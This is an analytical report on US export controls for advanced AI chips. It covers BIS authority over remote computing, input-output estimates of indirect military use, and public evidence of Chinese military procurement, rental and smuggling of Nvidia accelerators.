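BIS has now closed that route for designers based in China, the five countries above and a number of others, and for designers whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. These designers generally need to be "approved" or "authorised", and a factory must check both the designer's address and its parent's. If the designer has neither status, exporting a 3A090.a chip it designed requires a licence for any destination. BIS wants oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. Some of the burden falls on friendly countries.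 Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorised" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

### Whether BIS can regulate rented computing

For years BIS held that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. It said so in 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this support suggests that BIS thought it needed a new law. Congress hasn't passed the bill.

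The government answers that it is still controlling hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Under the rule, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as an "in-country transfer" of the chips, even if nobody moves them.

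The government's case looks strongest when a chip is sold. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS restrict exports and in-country transfers for particular end uses, and a seller who knows about the planned rental is still exporting a chip. The regulations already define an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user, which helps BIS with chips already installed. It is less clear what BIS can do to a foreign data centre that has imported nothing since the rule began. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale point out that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition these licences would lift.

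BIS's claim about the past is harder to accept. It says the 2023 wording "is not, and has never been limited" to companies that receive the chips, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Yet BIS had told cloud companies in published opinions that selling computing power wasn't covered. It can argue that those opinions were about the service, while the 2023 rule was about chips shipped on a Chinese company's behalf. That distinction is coherent, but a data centre operator could easily have missed it.

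### Models trained on lawfully placed chips

Suppose a French company lawfully buys H200s and trains a model on them in France. The model contains no American parts to count, and the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule covers chips, computers and the technology for them, but not the models they produce. The AI Diffusion Rule's abandoned control on model weights would have reached some models trained abroad through its own foreign direct product rule. The control covered certain advanced models whose developers kept the weights private, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

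The remaining control covers the computing used for training. A chip seller needs a licence if the computing exceeds the limit and the seller knows that a data centre's customer will train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one, even if the customer is outside the restricted countries. If a French company trains a model for its own business and a Chinese firm asks to buy a copy two years later, the seller could not have known about the request when it shipped the chips, so this control would not have required a licence. The French company might also publish the weights. The regulations don't apply to software and technology that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction, so a PLA laboratory could then download the model without anybody needing a licence.

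## Measuring indirect military use with input-output tables

A licence rule covers one product or one sale at a time. A government choosing which links of a supply chain to control also needs to know how much of each industry's output reaches armed forces, including output built into other products. Economists can estimate this from an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other industry and what it sells to final buyers such as households and armed forces.

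Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s and later applied it to military spending. In 1961 he and Marvin Hoffenberg used it in *The Economic Effects of Disarmament*, published in Scientific American, to forecast how sales and jobs would change if the government spent its military budget on other things. *The Economic Impact--Industrial and Regional--Of An Arms Cut* (Leontief, Morgan and colleagues, 1965) estimated which industries and regions would gain or lose if civilian demand rose to make up for an arms cut. Both studies estimated the effects on suppliers of losing an army's orders. Assessing export controls requires estimating what an army would lose without its suppliers, and much of the difficulty in using the method comes from that change.

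### Adding up the rounds of inputs

Suppose an economy has three industries. Electronics makers use $0.30 of chips for each dollar of electronics they produce, and chipmakers use $0.20 of materials for each dollar of chips. A grid of such numbers is called A:

| Input | Per $1 of electronics | Per $1 of chips | Per $1 of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
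| Materials | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The military buys $10 of electronics and nothing else. Civilians buy $40 of electronics, $25 of chips and $2 of materials.

To fill the military's order, electronics makers need $3 of chips (0.30 × $10). To make those chips, chipmakers need $0.60 of materials (0.20 × $3). If m is the list of what the military buys itself, multiplying it by A gives the inputs to those purchases, and multiplying by A again gives the inputs to the inputs. The total output needed for the military is

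m + Am + A²m + A³m + ...

Each term is one tier of the chain. The $10 of electronics is at tier 0, the $3 of chips at tier 1 and the $0.60 of materials at tier 2. The series stops there because materials need no inputs in this example.

Real supply chains contain loops. If materials plants used $0.10 of electronics per dollar of output, the $0.60 of materials would require another $0.06 of electronics, which would require $0.018 of chips, and so on. Each round multiplies the amount by 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.006, so later rounds are negligible. The military's $10 order would require $10.06 of electronics in total.

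Economists don't need to add the rounds one by one. Total output, x, has to cover what industries use up, Ax, plus what final buyers take, f. So x = Ax + f, which rearranges to

x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. (I − A)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse, which equals the infinite sum I + A + A² + ... as long as industries as a whole produce more than they use up. Replacing f with the military's purchases gives the output needed for the military alone.

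In the example without the loop, total output is $50 of electronics, $40 of chips ($15 for electronics makers and $25 for civilians) and $10 of materials ($8 for chipmakers and $2 for civilians). Dividing the military's requirement by the total gives its share:

| Industry | Needed for the military | Total output | Direct military share | Full military share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | $10 | $50 | 20% | 20% |
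| Chips | $3 | $40 | 0% | 7.5% |
| Materials | $0.60 | $10 | 0% | 6% |

Someone who looked only at direct sales would conclude that the army has no use for chips or materials.

The full share of an input is the average of its buyers' shares, weighted by how much each buys. Electronics makers buy $15 of the $40 of chips, and 20% of their output is military, which gives 7.5%. An input's share can therefore never exceed that of the buyer with the highest share, and it usually falls with each step up the chain as more civilian buyers enter. If a foreign supplier withheld some materials from this economy and every user lost the same proportion, 94% of the loss would fall on civilian purchases.

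### Military centrality and the military use measure

Alekseev and Lin call the full share "military centrality." Their general definition also adjusts for taxes on trade between companies, but the version they apply to real goods assumes there are none and is calculated the same way as the last column of the table.

A larger military budget raises each good's share but doesn't change the order of the goods. If the army in the example bought $20 of electronics instead of $10, the shares would rise to about 33%, 14% and 11%. Alekseev and Lin prove that the order stays the same if the army keeps buying the same mix of goods and neither wages nor production methods change. A researcher can therefore rank goods without knowing exactly how much a government spends on its military, which helps when part of the budget is secret.

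To calculate centrality, they combined the 2018 input-output table from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis with Census Bureau data on businesses, and worked out the military's purchases from published Pentagon contracts. They then matched industries to six-digit customs codes. Military spending in their data is about 3% of national income, so a good that made up the same share of military and civilian spending would have a centrality of about 3%.

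Purchases inside the United States give a better idea of what an army with few restrictions would choose to buy than American exports to China's army do, because those exports already reflect the controls. Alekseev and Lin point out that a measure based on those exports would give American nuclear warheads a centrality of zero for China, because neither government would allow the sale.

Centrality leaves out how easily a buyer could go elsewhere. Alekseev and Lin therefore divide it by the elasticity of substitution between supplying countries, a number that describes how strongly buyers react to relative prices. If the elasticity is 4 and one country's price rises by 1% against the others', buyers cut their purchases from that country by about 4% relative to the rest. The result is the military use measure:

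military use = military centrality ÷ elasticity of substitution

The elasticities are published estimates from American imports. None is below 1, so the measure runs from 0 to 1. Dividing by the elasticity follows from the paper's formula for the best export tax, in which a tax does less good if the buyer can easily replace the product.

Dividing by the elasticity can reverse a ranking. Suppose buyers in the three-industry economy could easily switch between foreign chip suppliers (an elasticity of 5) but had trouble replacing materials (an elasticity of 1.5). The score would be 7.5% ÷ 5, or 1.5%, for chips and 6% ÷ 1.5, or 4%, for materials. Materials would be the better target, even though they are further from the army and a smaller share of them goes to military use.

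### Comparing the measure with government lists

Alekseev and Lin tested the measure by checking whether goods with high scores are the ones governments control. They used US export restrictions announced after 2022 and the EU's 2018 dual-use list, to which they added arms, tanks and warships. They sorted about 5,100 goods into percentiles by score, calculated the share of goods controlled at each percentile, and fitted a curve.

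R² is the fraction of the variation in an outcome that a fitted curve accounts for. For the dual-use list, sorting goods by direct military sales gave an R² of 0.35, compared with 0.59 for centrality and 0.85 for the full measure. The corresponding figures for US restrictions were 0.29, 0.45 and 0.84. The chance of being on the dual-use list rose from 5% at the lowest score to 50% at the highest.

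The order of those three results is good evidence that indirect use matters. Officials wrote the lists without this formula, yet their choices match a measure of the whole supply chain much more closely than a measure of direct sales alone. The further improvement from 0.59 to 0.85 comes entirely from the elasticities, which suggests that officials also consider whether a buyer has alternatives, or at least tend to list goods with few suppliers.

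The R² of 0.85 is for averages of about 50 goods at each percentile, which remove most of the differences between individual products. It doesn't mean that the measure identifies controlled goods 85% of the time. In regressions on single products, the direct sales share accounts for about 2% of the variation in dual-use listing and the full measure for about 6%. Even at the top of the scale, a good has only an even chance of being listed. The score shows broad tendencies, but a licensing officer who used it to decide on a single product would often be wrong.

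When Alekseev and Lin compare goods within the same two-digit customs chapter and account for other characteristics such as trade and sales, the link between score and listing also weakens, by about a third for the EU list and about 70% for US restrictions. Much of the measure's success in matching US restrictions therefore seems to come from separating broad groups, such as machinery from food. Policy on AI chips depends on distinguishing between products in the same chapter.

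The analysis also covers companies on four American lists. Companies belong to industries and don't have a customs code, so it uses only centrality, ranked by percentile. Companies on the Military End-User List came from industries at about the 77th percentile on average. The average was 73 for the Unverified List of buyers whose good faith BIS could not confirm, 62 for the Entity List, and 51 for people and firms that have lost their export privileges. This order is sensible because companies in the last group are often there for breaking the rules, whatever they make.

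All these tests compare the measure with officials' judgements, and officials can be wrong about what armies use. Nobody has yet checked the scores against a large sample of parts from actual weapons, which would be a more direct test.

### Why aluminium powder comes first and chips come lower

Two kinds of aluminium powder have the highest scores, 0.66 and 0.64. Warships score 0.58 and tanks 0.56. Twelve of the top 15 goods are on the EU's dual-use list or a munitions list, and the exceptions are drilling platforms, dredgers and tugs.

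Aluminium powder surprisingly ranks above tanks. Nearly all tanks go to armies, so their centrality must be close to 1, and their score is lower only because buyers have some choice of supplier. Aluminium powder has a score of 0.66 and an elasticity of at least 1, so its centrality is at least 0.66, meaning that at least 66% of its output is attributed to the military in the data. The powder is a fuel in solid rockets and explosives, but manufacturers also use it in paints and pigments. Its high score may reflect the industry matched with its customs code as much as the powder itself.

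The scores for cruise ships and oil tankers raise the same suspicion. Both are 0.40, so the data must assign at least 40% of their output to the military, even though navies don't buy 40% of the world's cruise ships. American shipyards build both warships and civilian vessels, and the table apparently groups them in one industry, so much of the military share for destroyers is also attributed to cruise ships.

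Alekseev and Lin also scored the goods that the EU has identified since 2022 as critical on the battlefield in Ukraine. Most of these are on a shared list of 50 product types. According to the KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, the list ranges from the microelectronics in missiles to high-precision machine tools.

| Battlefield goods | Customs codes | Average percentile for military use |
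|---|---|---|
| Radio-electronics | 5 | 95 |
| Semiconductors | 4 | 74 |
| Navigation and optics | 25 | 62 |
| Manufacturing equipment | 16 | 53 |

A further 73 "economically critical" goods, which smugglers bring to Russia through third countries, average 68.

These are ranks, and the scores behind them are small. When Alekseev and Lin group goods by four-digit codes, half of the groups score below 0.7%, the score at the 74th percentile is about 1.5%, and the score at the 95th is between 3% and 5%. The "74" for semiconductors means that the average semiconductor code ranks above roughly three quarters of traded goods, not that armies take anywhere near 74% of the chips.

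The EU puts semiconductors in its highest priority group and radio-electronics in its second. Alekseev and Lin suggest that this may be the wrong way round. Armies can often use civilian versions of chips, and chips are easy to stockpile, so a missile maker has several ways to cope with a ban. They add that Nvidia's AI chips might be a chokepoint for innovation without being one for physical production. (A chokepoint is an input with few suppliers and no quick substitute.)

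The claim about production is convincing for ordinary chips. A missile needs a modest number of them, and many also go into consumer goods. The claim about innovation is a conjecture, because the model doesn't include flows of knowledge between industries, which Alekseev and Lin name as a subject for future research. Using the measure to correct the EU's ranking is also in some tension with the evidence for the measure, which is mainly that it agrees with such lists. The disagreement over semiconductors counts against the measure if the lists are a good standard, and the high R² is weaker evidence for it if they aren't.

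### A share of sales is not a degree of dependence

A chip shortage can affect the military very differently even when the military share is the same. In the three-industry economy, the army's suppliers use $3 of the $40 chip supply, or 7.5%. Suppose a foreign ban halves that supply to $20. If chipmakers cut every customer equally, the army's suppliers get $1.50 of chips and can deliver only half the electronics it ordered. But if the government orders chipmakers to serve the army first, its suppliers get the full $3 and civilians lose $20.

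A low share can therefore protect an army, because a small need is easier to meet from stocks, smuggled goods or goods diverted from civilian buyers. If the PLA needs only a small fraction of the accelerators in China, the total supply would have to fall very far before the PLA ran short, since Beijing puts the military first. Cutting the total would still slow Chinese AI as a whole, but that is a different aim from limiting military use.

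An input can also be hard to do without even when its share is tiny. Alekseev and Lin recount how the Pentagon found Chinese magnets in the radar of its F-35 fighter, an aircraft that costs more than $100 million. Each magnet costs about $2, and similar ones adjust the seats in Tesla cars. In one case, replacing the Chinese magnets with American ones would have cost $10.8 million and taken about 25,000 hours of work, so the Pentagon waived its rules instead. An input-output table would count the $2 price of a magnet but not the cost of replacing it.

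The elasticity is meant to correct for this but does so only partly. It measures how American importers switched between supplying countries when prices changed in ordinary years. Those changes were mostly small, and importers had time to adjust, whereas a sudden ban on one country's product is a much larger shock. The elasticity also doesn't measure whether an engineer could redesign a radar to use a different kind of magnet.

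How soon a good becomes useful to an army also matters. MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* describes how weapons and food help an army as soon as they reach the front, while other goods take much longer to affect a war. At the start of the First World War, Britain let its firms go on exporting cotton, jute and steel to Germany because it expected the fighting to end before Germany could make military use of them. A share of one year's sales does not reflect this delay, so it counts a shell and a steel bar alike. For a government worried about the PLA in 2035, a machine that takes five years to produce useful weapons could matter more than a shell.

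Machines cause a further problem because the A table in a standard set of national accounts covers only inputs that an industry uses up during the year. A lithography tool lasts for many years, so statisticians record its purchase separately, as investment. They treat the servers in a data centre the same way. The A table would therefore include the $0.20 of materials that a chip factory uses per dollar of chips but omit its lithography tools, even if the factory depended completely on them. This may be one reason manufacturing equipment ranks lowest of the four groups of battlefield goods, barely above the middle of all traded goods. Economists can spread the cost of a machine over the output it helps to make, but this requires much more data.

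Input-output analysis works worst for trained models. Suppose a company spends $100 million on computing to train a model, and earns 1% of its revenue from military customers. The method would assign 1% of the computing, or $1 million, to the military. But while a buyer who takes 1% of a steel mill's output gets only 1% of the steel, the military customers get the whole model. Training it would cost the same $100 million if they were the only customers, because copies for other customers add almost nothing to the cost. The military share of sales is therefore a poor measure of how much computing a military model took to train, and it would be zero for a model that the PLA downloaded free.

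### One row for every kind of chip

The table in the example has a single row for chips. Suppose $4 of the $40 of output is AI accelerators and the other $36 is ordinary chips. The military share of accelerators is 0% if the $3 of chips in the army's electronics are all ordinary, and 75% if they are all accelerators. Both cases produce the same table, with a 7.5% military share for chips.

A researcher who has only the input-output table must assume that military and civilian buyers get the same mix of products from every sector. The method therefore treats a dollar of electronics for a missile as if it used the same chips as a dollar of electronics for a games console. This does little harm for a product such as electricity, but it matters a great deal for chips, because even six-digit customs codes group data-centre processors with controllers for household appliances.

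The elasticity has the same weakness. Buyers of simple controllers can choose among many countries, and their choices help set the elasticity for the whole code. Processors may therefore look easy to buy from another supplier, even though hardly any supplier can match an H200. Dividing by that elasticity would make the score for accelerators too low.

Trade totals built from the scores have the same problems. Alekseev and Lin multiply each country's exports by the military use of each good, and find that China supplied 17% of the world total in 2015–2019, about as much as the United States (9%) and Germany (8%) together. This share reflects the kinds of goods China exports, but it doesn't show that the goods went to armies, because a shipment of Chinese circuits gets the same weight whether the buyer makes toys or guided bombs.

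Statisticians could split the chip row into accelerators and other chips if they had separate data on accelerator makers' output and customers. Estimating output is feasible because there are few sellers. Customers are harder to trace because many accelerators go first to a server maker and then to a cloud company, and military use depends on who rents the computing after that.

### American purchases in place of Chinese ones

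The scores are based on what the Pentagon buys, but American export controls mostly concern the PLA. Both militaries buy aircraft, warships and missiles, and their radars rely on the same physics, so American data are probably good enough for a broad ranking of goods.

The American data are a poorer guide to quantities in China. A force that is building ships quickly will need more steel and marine engines than one that is mostly maintaining a fleet. Production methods differ too. Where an American company buys a specialised chip, a Chinese company that can't get one may use several simpler chips, or do without. And published Pentagon contracts don't fully cover secret programmes, which may use some of the most advanced computing.

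China doesn't publish comparable contract data. For a separate simulation of a US–China conflict, Alekseev and Lin used a Chinese input-output table for 2018 and estimated the PLA's purchases from the revenue of publicly listed defence companies. They attribute most of the difference between the two countries' military purchases to this difference in sources. So a reader comparing the two tables can't tell how much of the gap reflects real differences in what the militaries buy.

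The 2018 table is a particular problem for AI because it describes production before the products that current controls target became important. Accelerators were then a small business, and armies bought few systems built on large models. National statistical offices take years to publish detailed tables, so even the newest one will lag well behind the chip trade.

### A table for AI computing

A purpose-built table could avoid some of these faults. In 2026 Tom Hwang, a Canadian government economist writing in a personal capacity, called for an input-output model of AI computing and said that nobody was building one. Hwang argued that a limit on chip exports affects cloud companies first, then the developers who rent from them, and then the businesses that build on the developers' models. Each group reacts to a different extent and after a different delay. Economists already trace such effects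 for steel tariffs, and Hwang had built models of this type at Statistics Canada for infrastructure projects worth more than $10 billion in total.

A commenter doubted that the data for an input-output model exist. The commenter wrote that little is known about which companies rent which chips from which cloud providers and in what volumes, especially in China. Little is also known about how easily buyers can substitute one chip for another and how many chips are smuggled. Information on chip sales has improved, but there is still little on who the buyers are. The commenter asked to hear from anyone who thought these gaps didn't matter for the model.

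Both accept that the data are missing. Hwang also wrote that no standard system tracks computing capacity across borders, that checks on exported chips are rudimentary, and that rented computing is especially hard to follow when resellers pass it on. Hwang proposed "compute accounts", modelled on national accounts, to record where capacity is, who buys it and what for. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) also lists supply chain mapping as an unsolved problem, along with verifying where chips are and what they are computing.

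The commenter's objection is serious for military use, because the amount being measured is small compared with the gaps in the data. Suppose a cloud company rents out $100 million of computing. It knows that $2 million goes to military contractors, but another $10 million goes through resellers whose customers it can't identify. The military share could be anywhere from 2% to 12%. An uncertainty of $10 million could be acceptable in a model of how a ban affects cloud revenue, but not in a model of military use, since customers with something to hide are more likely than others to buy through those resellers.

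The November 2026 rule may create some of the missing records. It requires exporters to collect information about data centres' customers, and some suppliers to report their deliveries each month. BIS could use those reports to fill in part of a table, though outside researchers probably won't see them. The reports also won't cover smuggled chips or identify customers that lie about who owns them.

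Estimating the elasticities requires observing how buyers respond when a price changes or a product disappears, so better records alone wouldn't be enough. Sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 to China have stopped and started several times since April 2025, which gives economists a few episodes to study. But Beijing was pressing companies to buy domestic chips over much of the same period, so a fall in purchases of American chips could reflect that pressure as easily as buyers' willingness to switch.

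A rough table would still be useful. Cells with unknown figures could hold ranges, and an analyst could then work out which gaps most affect the estimate of the military share. For the cloud company, money would be better spent on identifying the resellers' customers than on measuring the other $88 million more precisely.

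## How controlled chips and the models trained on them reach the Chinese military

An input-output table gives an average for a whole industry, so it can't show whether a particular chip reached the PLA. Analysts look for that evidence in paperwork, a surprising amount of which is public because the PLA advertises many smaller purchases online to attract bids from companies outside the traditional defence industry.

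Research groups and news agencies have searched these records for American AI chips and found plenty of demand, along with some purchases that probably went through. They have also found PLA units asking for Chinese AI models that civilian companies trained on American chips. A ban on selling chips to the military does not stop it from getting these models.

### What each kind of record can prove

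A military purchase often starts with a tender, a public request for bids. If a PLA laboratory publishes a tender for 16 accelerators, it shows that the laboratory wanted them, but not that any supplier could find them. A contract award is better evidence because it names a winner and usually a price. Chinese law also requires procurement agencies to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, according to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, a Reuters investigation in The Standard. A supplier could still pass that check and fail to deliver.

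| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | A unit wanted a certain chip, often for a stated task | Whether anybody supplied it |
| Contract award | Who won the order, and the price | Whether the goods arrived |
| Patent, research paper or laboratory website | Researchers say they used the chip | When they got it, and whether the sale was legal |
| Company register | Who owns a supplier | What the supplier shipped |
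| Customs data | Goods of a broad type crossed a border | Which chips they were, and who ended up with them |
| Indictment | What prosecutors allege about particular shipments | Whether a court will agree |

In 2022 Sitonholy, then an "elite partner" of Nvidia, won a contract worth about $117,000 to supply accelerators to a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force. The Wire China reported in June 2026 that the award doesn't show whether Sitonholy delivered them. But in 2024 the US Commerce Department imposed sanctions on the company for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. Together, the award and the sanctions make it likely that Sitonholy supplied the PLA with something American, though not certain that it delivered this order.

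Ownership records often support only tentative conclusions. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced the owners of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS concluded only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

Customs data can reveal large flows because two governments record the same trade. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such a gap can also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going, so a Malaysian server sold through Hong Kong can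 appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's as an export to China. Neither country's figures show whether the servers went to military or civilian users.

### Chips bought through intermediaries and universities

The PLA was ordering American AI chips before the current controls began. In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study of 24 contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. CSET identified 97 individual AI chips in those contracts, nearly all designed by American companies, and found no orders for high-end Chinese ones.

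The sample is very small, but the study's advice still looks sound. CSET argued that the United States couldn't do much to keep chips from particular users in China, because the PLA had so many possible suppliers and often bought finished systems from civilian firms. It proposed controls based on a chip's technical features, and BIS took that approach in October 2022.

A later CSET study collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found 1,560 different winners. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, close to three-quarters reported no state ownership, and most of those were founded after 2010, according to the full report. BIS can add suppliers to the Entity List, but the list will always lag behind a market with so many young companies.

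CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These are requests rather than awards, and they include drones, data storage and virtual reality, so the figure is not a count of requests for chips. Many of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than large programmes.

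CSET acknowledges that the study leaves out classified purchases and can't show whether a request led to a working system. The documents are no longer online, and CSET doesn't cite individual ones because they are sensitive, so outsiders can't easily check how it read them.

The most specific evidence on chips comes from an April 2026 follow-up, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which reports hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100s, enough to fill two ordinary servers. Exporters have needed a licence to send the H100, on which Nvidia based the H200, to China since 2022. The laboratory wanted to use the chips with two Chinese language models to study electromagnetic and infrared characteristics,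 which could help a sensor recognise an aircraft or a ship.

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, has published a larger set of chip records. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a specific accelerator. WireScreen examined 20 purchases in detail and mapped 374 companies connected to them, from large listed firms to companies with a single employee.

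| Nvidia chip | Records naming it | Status for China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 (a slower A100 for China) | 70 | restricted since October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 (a slower H100 for China) | 17 | restricted since October 2023 |

Some of the buyers were operational units. In January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit sought servers with A100-class chips and required that they run hashcat, a widely used password-cracking program. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 servers at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university. That price covers the whole cluster, not just the American chips.

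WireScreen has a commercial reason to make hidden military suppliers look alarming, and its headline overstates what its data show. The Wire China, which shares a founder with WireScreen, wrote that the records don't show whether controlled items reached the military. But Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* reports that WireScreen's John Costello, who wrote the analysis, said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Some of the 177 records for the A100 may also date from before the chip was restricted, because the data start in 2019.

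WireScreen's evidence of demand is convincing because CSET found the same thing in documents it collected separately. Patents are better evidence of actual use, since researchers have little reason to name hardware they never had. BusinessWorld reported in October 2025 that Reuters had found 35 patent applications from the previous two years in which academics at the National University of Defense Technology and seven other defence-focused universities referred to using A100s. Fifteen applications from the same institutions cited Huawei's Ascend chips. The patents are weaker evidence that the controls failed, because Reuters couldn't tell whether the institutions had bought the A100s before the ban.

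Universities are a useful channel for the PLA because they do civilian and military research in the same buildings. Between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. The chips were often one item in a much larger order. For a 2024 New York Times investigation, C4ADS had reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips.

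Few of those 56 chips have a clear link to a weapon. One C4ADS example is a tender, not yet awarded, from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s to help operate a container terminal remotely. The stated concern is that the university has supplied a ship design institute owned by a state defence company. That connection is thin, since many large engineering universities around the world do some defence work. The C4ADS figures show that restricted chips still get into China, but they are weaker evidence of what the PLA does with them.

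Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an is a more troubling case. It researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. The university bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, about $65,000 each, according to The Standard. It got them from a little-known Chinese supplier. The new US policy allowing some H200 sales doesn't cover blacklisted buyers. The chips were for the management school, but nothing in the record would prevent another department from using them.

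A blacklisted university can also legally buy Nvidia products that are made outside the United States, fall below the technical thresholds and don't contain too many controlled inputs, according to a July 2026 report in The Wire China. The Wire China found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply Entity List organisations with military ties. The records didn't show that every deal included Nvidia products, so a contract between an Nvidia partner and a defence university is a reason to look closer but doesn't by itself prove a violation.

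### Rented computing

Military laboratories that can't buy AI chips may be able to rent them. In January 2026, the cybersecurity school at Northwestern Polytechnical University awarded two seven-month contracts, each worth about 441,000 yuan, for access to eight-chip H200 servers. The school wanted the servers to adapt AI models and train them further. In April, another of the university's institutes bought time on at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow.

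If each January contract covered one server, the university paid about 7,900 yuan per chip per month. The price it later paid to buy an H200 would cover more than four and a half years of rental at that rate. A renter also doesn't have to find a server, electricity or someone to do repairs. For a short research project, renting would make sense even if every chip were legal.

PLA units have also rented computing power. McFaul and Bresnick describe a July 2024 request for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, which required the supplier to be able to provide A100s or the older V100s. WireScreen found that the PLA's logistics force agreed to a framework worth 20 million yuan with Paratera, a listed Chinese company that sells computing time. Another Chinese supplier charged 10 yuan an hour for each H800. At that price, 20 million yuan would rent about 230 H800s around the clock for a year.

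These arrangements are hard for BIS to stop because the PLA can use the chips without possessing them. A civilian data centre in China may have bought the chips legally, before a ban or under a licence, or it may have bought smuggled ones. Either way, the PLA sends the data centre a job and gets back a result, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect. The conditions on H200 exports require safeguards against remote use by military customers, but BIS has to rely heavily on the Chinese buyer to apply them.

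The November 2026 rule on data centres covers chips outside China. Its limit is equivalent to about 758 H200s, some 95 times an eight-chip rental, so a laboratory's small job wouldn't reach it alone. Other rules may forbid the rental if the data centre knows who the customer is, but that is doubtful when the customer comes through a reseller.

A Bloomberg review, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, found at least seven universities with military ties seeking access to H200s, some by lease. More than 25 were using or seeking older Nvidia chips. Bloomberg found no evidence that any of them had broken export controls or wanted large numbers of chips. Many wanted a single eight-chip server. That is far too little to train a leading model, but Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said it was enough to adapt a published Chinese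 model for cyber operations or for developing autonomous weapons.

### How the known purchases compare with total smuggling

The purchases that researchers can link to military buyers are tiny beside estimates of all the AI chips smuggled into China.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced the first widely used estimate of chip smuggling. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 restricted chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from roughly 20,000 to 800,000. It drew on press reports and on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for restricted chips.

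Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the estimate to the end of 2025. It measures computing in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip counts as more than one H100. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the AI computing in China, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached its estimate by calculating the same quantity in two ways. The first calculation starts outside China with chips that prosecutors or journalists say have been diverted or gone missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers inside China by how much each one sells. The central estimates were 530,000 and 700,000, which are fairly close given how little anyone knows about this market.

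Both calculations depend on guesses. The calculation from diverted chips assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling, a rate Epoch AI based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. About nine-tenths of the alleged diversion comes from two cases. One is Megaspeed, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of its missing chips reached China. The other concerns $2.5 billion of servers from the American company Supermicro. Prosecutors have explicitly said that $510 million worth of those servers reached China, but have not said so about the rest. Courts have yet to confirm most of the allegations Epoch AI counted. The calculation from sales inside China borrows from CNAS's model, so the two groups' similar results for 2024 do not independently confirm each other.

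| What was counted | Period | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| One PLA laboratory's request (McFaul and Bresnick) | May 2025 | 16 |
| Purchases by universities and institutes (C4ADS) | July 2025 to mid-January 2026 | at least 56 |
| Alleged diversion and resale (Epoch AI) | 2024–2025 | about 157,000 |
| All smuggling, central estimate (Epoch AI) | 2024–2025 | about 466,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 280,000 chips in 2025, or 140,000 in an average half-year. The 56 chips that C4ADS found equal one in 2,500 of that half-year average. C4ADS counted only chips that public documents explicitly mention, so the true number is almost certainly higher. But even 5,600 chips, a hundred times as many, would be only 4% of the number smuggled in an average half-year.

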